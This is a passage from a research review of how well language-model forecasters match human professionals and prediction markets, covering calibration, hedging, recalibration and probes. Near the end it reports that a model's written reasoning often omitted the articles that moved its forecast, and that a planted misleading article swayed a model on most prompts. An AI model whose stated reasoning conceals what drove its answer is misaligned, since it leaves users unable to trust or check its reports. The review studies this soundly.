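A score of −20.0 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it 57%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better.

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but he works with a company that makes one of the bots.

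The best systems therefore no longer trail the professionals by the large margins of 2024 and 2025, though an ordinary bot still may. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

### Is the human comparison fair?

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that the human forecasts are two years old and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

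FutureEval's design addresses much of this objection, because its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season and could discuss them. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as support, saying that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was true of several earlier seasons, but not of spring or summer 2026.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. This put the models at a disadvantage in the early comparisons. The disadvantage is smaller for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

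Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can approach with climate data, while its own clients ask about new political crises and emerging risks. The criticism is fair, and a new human round wouldn't resolve it, because systems that match people on questions with plenty of data may do worse on questions with little. Alexander raises a similar doubt about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

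### What a market price adds

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, as it stood ten days before the deadline. Developers can therefore get a good score by copying it. To show how good, Dominus uses the benchmark's published scale, on which a higher number is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(difficulty-adjusted Brier score)).

| Forecaster on market questions | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
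|---|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50% unless they had the market price. Having the price made their forecasts much better, but copying it would have worked better still, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

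Calibration was part of what they borrowed. People in these markets lose money or points when they are wrong, and their combined forecasts are usually well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, despite biases in some important areas.

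Suppose a model would give a 95% probability on its own to events that happen 75% of the time, and the market price is 75%. If the model averages the two, its forecast is 85%, so its overconfidence falls from 20 percentage points to 10. If it copies the price, the overconfidence disappears. In both cases, the model would be just as overconfident as before on a question without a market. The price also reflects recent news that the baseline models otherwise lacked, so the improvement in the table can't be attributed to the market's calibration alone.

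Good Judgment suspects that the top systems also rely on market prices. It notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. But about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so even an independent forecaster's answers would resemble the prices. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The superforecasters and Cassi's system both scored better than they would have by copying the prices, so they must have done more than copy.

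It is less clear that anyone can reliably beat the market. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the deadline. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is demanding because the price on the deadline was ten days newer than the price given in the question.

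*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets on Kalshi, an American exchange, at five points in each market's life, without showing them the market price. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's just after trading opened, but 83% higher just before it closed. It was also better than the market when the price was between 40% and 60%, and worse when the price was near 0% or 100%. The market's errors are tiny when the answer is nearly known, so a small mistake by the model looks large in percentage terms.

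These results suggest that models can do more than repeat the crowd's forecast. When Claude disagreed with a market price near 50% by more than 20 percentage points, its forecast beat the price in 81% of 68 comparisons. However, this was a backtest with date-limited search, so some outcomes may have leaked, and Claude could have found the price while searching.

### Calibration on KalshiBench

A system can match superforecasters' scores and still be overconfident, if better information makes up for it. To detect overconfidence, researchers have to compare forecasts with outcomes at each level of confidence. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this with KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Nel told five models to be calibrated and had them answer without search.

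Nel reports severe overconfidence, with an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 using extended reasoning. Much of that figure is probably due to a scoring error. The prompt asked for a Yes or No and then for the probability of Yes, but GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once. It had apparently given its confidence in its own answer, so a No with 95% confidence would be scored as a 95% chance of Yes. The same problem probably affected Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores.

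Three of the other models also gave far fewer numbers below 50% than No answers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 gave nearly as many, 177 compared with 191, so its ECE of 0.120 is more reliable.

Nel also reports how confident the models were in their chosen answers, which avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Answers correct | Average confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 21% |
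| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65% | 80% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 31% |

All five models were overconfident on this measure too, but by 4 to 16 percentage points rather than the 30 or 40 that a reader might infer from the published ECEs. The overconfidence is clear in forecasts made with over 90% confidence, which a calibrated model would get wrong less than 10% of the time.

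Claude's forecasts also show which way the errors went. The table combines Nel's ten groups into five:

| Stated chance of Yes | Average forecast | Events that happened | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 10% | 19% | 68 |
| 20 to 40% | 30% | 34% | 73 |
| 40 to 60% | 50% | 34% | 70 |
| 60 to 80% | 69% | 64% | 53 |
| 80 to 100% | 91% | 69% | 36 |

The lowest forecasts were too low and the highest too high, which is overconfidence. There may also be some yes-bias, because forecasts above 50% averaged 14 percentage points too high, while those below 50% averaged only 3 points too low. The top group had 36 questions, so the size of its error is uncertain.

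### Does more reasoning make models overconfident?

GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE, and Nel concludes from this that extended reasoning harms calibration. The scoring problem undermines this conclusion, and Nel compares GPT-5.2 with other companies' models, not GPT-5.2 at different levels of reasoning. Lee and colleagues' results also count against the conclusion, since without search, GPT-5.2 had a better Brier score than Claude Opus 4.5 on their Kalshi questions.

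In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, one standard and one with more reasoning, using the same prompt. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version, where zero is the average for all bots in the contest. These scores reflect calibration along with everything else that makes a forecast accurate, so more reasoning could have made the models slightly more overconfident while giving them better grounds for their forecasts. But because the log score penalizes confident misses heavily, a large increase in overconfidence would probably have shown up in the results.

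*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers general tasks rather than forecasts. It found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates, and that overconfidence depended heavily on difficulty, with models most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

### Newer calibration results

The models in KalshiBench are now about a year old, and later studies differ on how overconfident their successors are. Li and colleagues gave six models only the text of each Polymarket question. On the questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the average rate of Yes outcomes. Newer versions did no better than older ones.

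For Claude Opus, Li and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Its square root is about 0.11, so a typical gap was about 11 percentage points, similar to Claude's on KalshiBench. But perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181. The model's larger weakness was that, without news, it could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones.

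Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.189 on Polymarket questions, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) measured 0.273 on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold, without live information. That is worse than answering 50% every time. Its AUC was 0.677, so it ranked events by likelihood better than chance, but its probabilities were too badly calibrated for this to help its Brier score. A model's calibration evidently depends on the questions and the prompt, so one benchmark can't show how overconfident it is in general.

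Live tests also show differences between models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four frontier agents' forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. Sport has more published predictions than almost any other subject. If those predictions alone determined how confident models are, the agents' calibration would probably have been more similar.

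In the most extreme recent result, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. It gave an average chance of 62% and settled 10%. Its ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between those two figures, so nearly all of its errors were toward overconfidence. This fits Michael and colleagues' finding about hard tasks, since open conjectures are among the hardest there are. The result is weaker evidence about forecasts of elections or prices, where the outcome doesn't depend on the model's ability.

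### What success says about the training text

The leading forecasting systems use language models that learned from web text, including text by pundits and promoters. Any harm from that text can therefore be overcome well enough to produce good forecasts. The benchmarks can't show how large the harm was, because the leading systems add so much to the model.

According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), developers usually add a "scaffold", a program that leads a model through a long research process with prompts and tools. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning. Some developers also use models they have trained to forecast. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind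 the specialized systems.

In the prompt for all its own bots, which are simple, Metaculus asks for the outcome if nothing changes and for a scenario in which the answer is No. It also reminds the bots that the world usually changes slowly. These instructions discourage yes-bias and the dramatic predictions that Tetlock's experts got wrong. Metaculus then runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. Its best bot of this kind ranked second in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th in spring 2026, as other developers' more elaborate systems improved.

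If web text made a model's forecasts ten percentage points too extreme, and its developer noticed this on old questions and corrected for it, the system would get the same score as one whose model never had the problem. Search could also hide the problem by supplying facts that justify more confident forecasts.

Competition may also hide or even reward overconfidence, even with a proper scoring rule, because the prize goes to whoever comes first. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a close presidential election that affects many other questions. A forecaster who bets everything on one candidate does very well half the time, and so is more likely to top the leaderboard than one who honestly says 50%. With hundreds of entries, some forecasters who make such bets will be lucky.

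Tests without search, market prices or a scaffold come closer to showing how a model forecasts on its own. Models are often overconfident in these tests, as on KalshiBench. But every model tested on KalshiBench had also gone through post-training, which could have caused the overconfidence just as easily as web text.

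## Hedged and vague answers

A model can also fail by committing too little. Suppose the evidence justifies a 90% chance that the prime minister will lose a confidence vote. A model that hedges might answer 65%, and one that gives most events a low probability by default might answer 15%. In ordinary conversation, a model might write that "the government's position could become difficult", which no result of the vote could contradict.

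Hedging produces a calibration error in which events forecast at 65% happen more often than that, and events forecast at 35% happen less often. Researchers can detect a low default by also asking the question in reverse, because the two probabilities will add up to less than 100%. Neither test works on prose without a number, so a reader has to check whether the text names an event, a deadline and a degree of certainty.

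### Hedging toward 50%

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around GPT-4 that searched the news and combined six forecasts. It had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 test questions, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). On the questions used for tuning, the system beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, but did worse when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues guessed that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

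Other parts of the system could have had the same effect. To prevent overconfidence, the researchers trained one of its models on forecasts they had averaged with the crowd's. Combining forecasts can also make them too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%. Together, the evidence justifies 94%, but the average of their forecasts is 80%.

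*AIA Forecaster* describes the same fault in a system that used OpenAI's o3 model and also attributes it to post-training. Moving the system's averaged forecasts away from 50% improved their Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. But moving forecasts away from 50% also improved the median forecasts of superforecasters, who have had no post-training. The best correction would turn a 70% forecast into about 81% for the superforecasters and 87% for the system. Much of the caution may therefore come from combining forecasts, though the system needed a larger correction.

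In one of the report's examples of hedging, the model forecast whether a swimming world record would stand for the next month. It lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Some caution was sensible because the month included the Paris Olympics, when records are more likely to be broken. The record stood, and the change worsened the model's Brier score by only 0.0005.

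### The advantage of answering "unlikely"

Defaulting to a low probability can look like skill, because most events that people ask about don't happen. The table gives the expected scores of someone who answers 10% to every question.

| Share of events that happen | Brier score for always saying 10% | Correct if 10% counts as "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.21 | 75% |
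| 50% | 0.41 | 50% |

If 10% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. A calibrated forecaster who gives every event either 80% or 20% gets a worse score, 0.16. A low Brier score therefore means little until you compare it with the score for always forecasting the average rate, as Li and colleagues did for their Polymarket questions.

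In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. With a simple prompt, the model scored 0.122 and the market 0.133 (lower is better). When the researchers gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the market scored better, with 0.175 to the model's 0.196. They concluded that the model had done well because it gave low probabilities by default, not because it could forecast.

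That conclusion goes too far. The published scores imply that about 25% of the events happened, so always answering 25% would have scored about 0.19. The model did much better, so it could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The equal weighting also favours higher forecasts, since it scores them as if half the events had happened.

The reversed questions are better evidence of a low default. The model gave the events an average probability of 25% and their opposites an average of 60%, which add up to only 85%. Averaging the 25% with the 40% implied by the opposites, as in the formula for OptimismBench, gives 32%, almost the same as the market's average of 33%. The model's low default happened to bring its forecasts closer to the true rate than the market's forecasts were.

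### What newer models do

Newer models lean in different directions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned toward Yes, DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned toward No.

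None of the six models got more than 53% right, while always answering No would have scored 57%. This comparison may be unfair, because the models' scores combine each question with a reversed version to cancel out any bias toward Yes or No. Always answering No to both versions would score 50%. The models were also overconfident on these questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.31, so hedging wasn't their main problem.

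Other tests of hedging have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues gave models news and market prices, and found that most gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout was especially unlikely to give probabilities near 0 or 100%. On KalshiBench, where models had neither news nor market prices, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were too extreme. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent error in either direction when it averaged seven models' forecasts of football matches.

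Differences between prompts may explain some of the disagreement. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, warns models that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" will lower their scores. Such a warning might stop a model from hedging when it otherwise would. The tests also gave models different amounts of information, and a forecast of 60% can be too confident for a model with no news but not confident enough for one that has read the latest vote count.

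### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

People often judge a model's confidence by its wording rather than by a number. To be useful, words such as "probably" should appear in answers that are right at a predictable rate, and that rate should be similar across subjects. Studies have tested this on questions with known answers, but not on forecasts.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions and recorded whether they hedged without being told to. They also asked each question with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. For these incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

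Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. But three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording was only 0.56. The study may understate how informative the wording was, because it counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" with plain statements.

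In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty words keep their meaning. They asked seven models questions from seven datasets, on subjects including maths, medicine and law, and measured how often answers containing each word or phrase were right. If a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 80% of the time, they treated the phrase as meaning 80% for that model, then checked whether that figure held on new questions.

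On new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points. On other datasets it was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for numbers the models stated directly. The ranking of the words also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, so a phrase that signalled a more reliable answer in medicine might signal a less reliable one in law. GPT-4o's words were more stable, with errors of 9 points on the same dataset and 12 on others, but its stated numbers had an error of 8 points.

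In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested the same idea with 13 newer models and 11 datasets. They measured how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked again, rather than how accurate it was. They told the models to mark uncertainty in words, then compared each word's average consistency with the consistency of new sentences that used it.

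GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because all its words had similar consistency, so mistaking one for another added little error. Most models seemed to rank their words in a stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

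A developer could correct the wording after the model has answered. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using past accuracy, and have a model rewrite the answer with a hedge that fits. They treat each hedge as a spread of probabilities because readers interpret it differently, although they used language models in place of readers to build their list of hedges. Their method improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of questions. The other two studies suggest that a correction learned on one subject may not work on another.

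### Why forecasting benchmarks miss vague answers

ForecastBench, FutureEval and KalshiBench all require a number. Even the open-ended questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) require a short answer with a probability. Benchmark designers also remove vague questions before any model sees them. A model that gives hedged, vague answers in conversation can still get an excellent score, because these tests don't allow such answers.

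Studies of research ideas come closer to scoring free-form forecasts. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent machine-learning papers and asked them to predict five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model judged whether papers from roughly the next four months matched those ideas. Separately, without seeing the later papers, it rated how specific and testable 832 of the forecasts were.

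The vaguest group of forecasts matched a later paper 41% of the time, and the most specific group 21%. With one prompting method, at least one of Qwen2.5-7B's five ideas had a match in 95% of tests, against 76% for GPT-4.1, a stronger model. Qwen's ideas were also much broader, scoring 6.6 on a 12-point scale of generality, against 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. The study can't show how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness, because the models, methods and topics differed too. But a benchmark that counts matches without penalizing broad claims risks rewarding vagueness, which also protects pundits from being proved wrong.

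Newer models can be specific when the task calls for it. Wu and colleagues asked models to propose solutions to scientific problems that researchers later solved, and scored the answers out of 10 for specificity and for resemblance to the actual solution. GPT-5.4's answers were more specific than GPT-4o's (6.2 versus 2.9), which makes them easier to check, but they were only a little closer to the actual solutions (3.3 versus 2.2).

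*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) required research proposals to state what result would refute them. Most models did this well enough that the judge found a difference between two proposals on this point in only 33 of 180 comparisons. The judge did detect the change when the researchers deliberately weakened this part of a proposal. Models that give vague answers by default may therefore still be able to make checkable claims when asked.

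None of these studies measures how often models give uncheckable forecasts in ordinary conversation. To find out, researchers could collect models' answers to questions such as "What will happen to the government?" and count the predictions that have a clear event, date and probability.

### Turning a vague forecast into a question

On 17 April 2023, SpaceX postponed the launch of its Starship rocket because of a frozen valve. Suppose a model had written that day, "Starship will probably make a successful first flight soon, although further delays are possible." Starship lifted off on 20 April and broke up about four minutes later.

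The sentence leaves "successful", "soon" and "probably" undefined. The table shows three ways to define the first two. For "probably", it uses the ends of Sherman Kent's range for "probable", about 63% and 87%.

| Will Starship... | Verdict | Brier score at 63% | Brier score at 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the launchpad by 30 April? | Yes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| leave the launchpad by 19 April? | No | 0.40 | 0.76 |
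| complete its planned flight by 30 April? | No | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The same sentence can score anywhere from 0.02 to 0.76, depending on how its terms are defined. Anyone who chooses the definitions after the launch can make the model look excellent or terrible, so the model should define its terms before the outcome is known.

A real question about this launch, printed by Halawi and colleagues, shows how detailed a good definition must be. It required Starship to leave the launchpad "intact and under its own power" before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The first condition stops an explosion on the pad from counting as a launch. The time zone matters because Starship launches from Texas, and 11:30 pm there on 30 April is already 1 May in Eastern Time. Bosse and colleagues' AI agents screen questions using a checklist that covers such details, as well as whether a threshold means "at least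 50%" or "more than 50%".

### Possible causes

Vague web text is a plausible reason that models write vague prose, since the base models that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested already tended to hedge. But it is a poor explanation for why models give cautious probabilities, because a model that copied the probabilities of experts like those Tetlock studied would be overconfident.

The evidence about post-training is mixed. A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores should teach a chat model to hedge less in words, but may affect its stated probabilities differently. In the risk-score study, chat models' stated probabilities were less extreme and less biased than base models', so any learned caution was an improvement. Post-training may also push some model families toward low estimates by default, since it lowered every Qwen model's score on OptimismBench.

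Some forecasts that look hedged reflect justified uncertainty. A reader of the LessWrong post *Approaching human level forecasting with language models* commented that Halawi and colleagues' system was mostly well calibrated. If so, a forecast near 50% may have been the best estimate the model could make from the information it had, and the crowd may have known more.

Results from *AIA Forecaster* support this. Without search, the system scored 0.361 on 64 live markets, much worse than if it had always answered 50%. It needed more caution on those questions, though its usual step of moving forecasts away from 50% may have added to the error. With search, it scored 0.100.

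Researchers could separate hedging from justified doubt by varying the evidence while keeping the question the same. If a model is given only the date of a confidence vote, a forecast near the rate at which such votes succeed is reasonable. If the model still answers 60% after reading that a clear majority of members have publicly promised to vote against the prime minister, it is hedging.

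## Recovering better probabilities from a finished model

Suppose a finished model gives 90% to events that happen 75% of the time, and 60% to events that happen 55% of the time. It is overconfident but ranks the events correctly, so a fixed rule that lowers both numbers would correct its forecasts. The error would be in how the model states its confidence, not in what it has learned about the events. If a model copies columnists' habits with numbers from web text, its probabilities could be distorted but still in the right order. False beliefs learned from the columnists' predictions would instead put events in the wrong order, which no rule applied to the probabilities alone could fix.

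Nearly all the methods below that adjust a model's probabilities use known outcomes to do so, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the right probability was in the model all along. Similarly, a person can sincerely be 90% sure of predictions that turn out right 75% of the time, and someone who has seen the outcomes can correct them.

### Correcting the stated number

The most common correction is Platt scaling. It works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

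corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a.

Researchers choose the values of a and c that give the best log score on resolved questions. An a below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, an a above 1 moves them away from it, and a c below 1 lowers every forecast.

A forecast of 90% has odds of 9, and 75% has odds of 3. Because 3 is the square root of 9, setting a = 0.5 and c = 1 turns 90% into 75%. It also turns 60% into 55% and 10% into 25%. If events forecast at 90% happen 75% of the time, the correction improves their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19.

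Setting a = 1 and c = 1/3 also turns 90% into 75%, but it turns 10% into about 4%. That would suit a model with a yes-bias, whose low forecasts are also too high, while a = 0.5 suits an overconfident model, so researchers need outcomes for both low and high forecasts to choose between the settings. Neither setting changes the order of the forecasts, so the AUC stays the same.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, which was most of their deficit. It improved the scores of three trained models by at most 0.007. The researchers fitted each correction to outcomes from the same field as the test questions, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

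A correction can also lower calibration error by discarding information. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which is not about forecasting, describes corrections that often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03. The corrected scores were then nearly useless for telling cases apart, like the forecasts of someone who answers 29% to every question.

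### Corrections on new kinds of questions

A correction fitted to one set of questions may not suit another. Dai, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) with their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. The calibrator is a language model with one billion parameters. It reads a question and another model's forecast, then produces a distribution of possible probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast.

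The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be, because a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean get the same score. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match human forecasts, using the range of probabilities that people gave for Metaculus questions and the range of prices over time for Polymarket questions.

On 1,614 later questions from the same two sites, Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error (ECE) from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The new calibrator reached 0.027 and 0.125, so Platt scaling achieved about four-fifths of its improvement in Brier score. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.061. Most of Claude's disadvantage therefore came from being worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which recalibration can't fix.

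The researchers then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi that resolved after August 2025. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Correction | ECE, original sites | ECE, Kalshi | Brier, original sites | Brier, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
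| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.133 | 0.228 |

Isotonic regression replaces each forecast with the observed frequency for similar forecasts, without reversing their order. On Kalshi, both ordinary corrections made the model's calibration worse.

A likely reason is that outcomes were less lopsided on Kalshi. On the original sites, about 83% of the corrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% despite an AUC of only 0.66, which suggests that most questions there resolved the same way, presumably No. On Kalshi, only 60% were on the right side. A correction that lowered forecasts to fit the original sites would have lowered them too much on Kalshi. The study's version of Platt scaling was also weaker than the formula above, because it used the probability instead of the odds and so couldn't leave calibrated forecasts unchanged. But isotonic regression doesn't have that limitation,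 and it failed too.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator probably transferred better because it takes the question as input and can adjust its corrections by subject. Still, its Brier score of 0.228 on Kalshi is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The Kalshi test also covered corrections to only two models, both from the Qwen family.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) handles the same problem with a separate adjustment for each source of questions. The paper describes its model as overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a statistics database. But the adjustment changes only c, so it can raise or lower all the forecasts for a source but can't move them toward the middle when they are too extreme at both ends.

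### Reading confidence from internal activity

Another approach estimates the model's confidence from its internal activity instead of the number it writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer had trained to forecast. They used short-answer questions from the OpenForesight collection, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts included news articles. The model reasoned, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct.

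The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above that. Answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token it processes. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to turn these numbers into a probability that the answer would prove correct. A probe summarizes the numbers across all the tokens, for example by averaging them, then converts a weighted sum of the results into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights to improve its log score on resolved questions and leaves the forecasting model unchanged. The researchers also trained probes for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

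| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The Eternis result doesn't establish Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The probe was no better than the stated number at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its only advantage was better calibration, which it had learned from thousands of outcomes. Platt scaling might have improved the stated number just as much, but the researchers don't report that comparison for forecasts. In a similar comparison on maths problems, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

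The Eternis probe also appears to have been chosen from 756 combinations of layer, probe type and reading position based on results on the test questions, which would make its results look slightly better than they should. The probe reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by about half on the main test, but by less on questions from other sources: 28% on sports questions and 21% on questions from Al Jazeera's news.

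GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence that a model can contain information missing from its stated confidence. A probe of the model had a higher AUC than the model's stated confidence, and no correction that preserves the ranking of forecasts can raise the AUC. The probe still had an advantage of 0.110 after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability while reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left an advantage of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

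Even so, the probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard, rather than finding a judgment the model had already made. Dai and colleagues' calibrator reached an AUC of 0.650 on yes-or-no questions when it saw only the question, so wording alone can help predict outcomes. Training a probe on some subjects and testing it on very different ones would help separate these explanations, as would comparing it with a classifier that reads only the question.

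### Forecasts made before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning determines the forecast. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once. On 67% of questions in the main test, this immediate answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

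The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions, so persuasive stories written during reasoning are unlikely to be the main source of this model's overconfidence. This may not apply to systems that search for news as they reason, because this model had all its articles from the start.

The researchers found that the articles strongly influenced the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B. When they added one fabricated, misleading article to each of 489 prompts, the model adopted the article's claims and openly cited it on 81% of the questions. They observe that the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. A confident column found by a search tool could presumably mislead it in the same way.

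The 8B model's written reasoning did not reliably show which real articles affected its forecast. Of 460 cases where removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, 23% showed no change in the reasoning beyond normal variation. Across both experiments, a probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time, so a probe could help users notice an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

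### Averaging several forecasts

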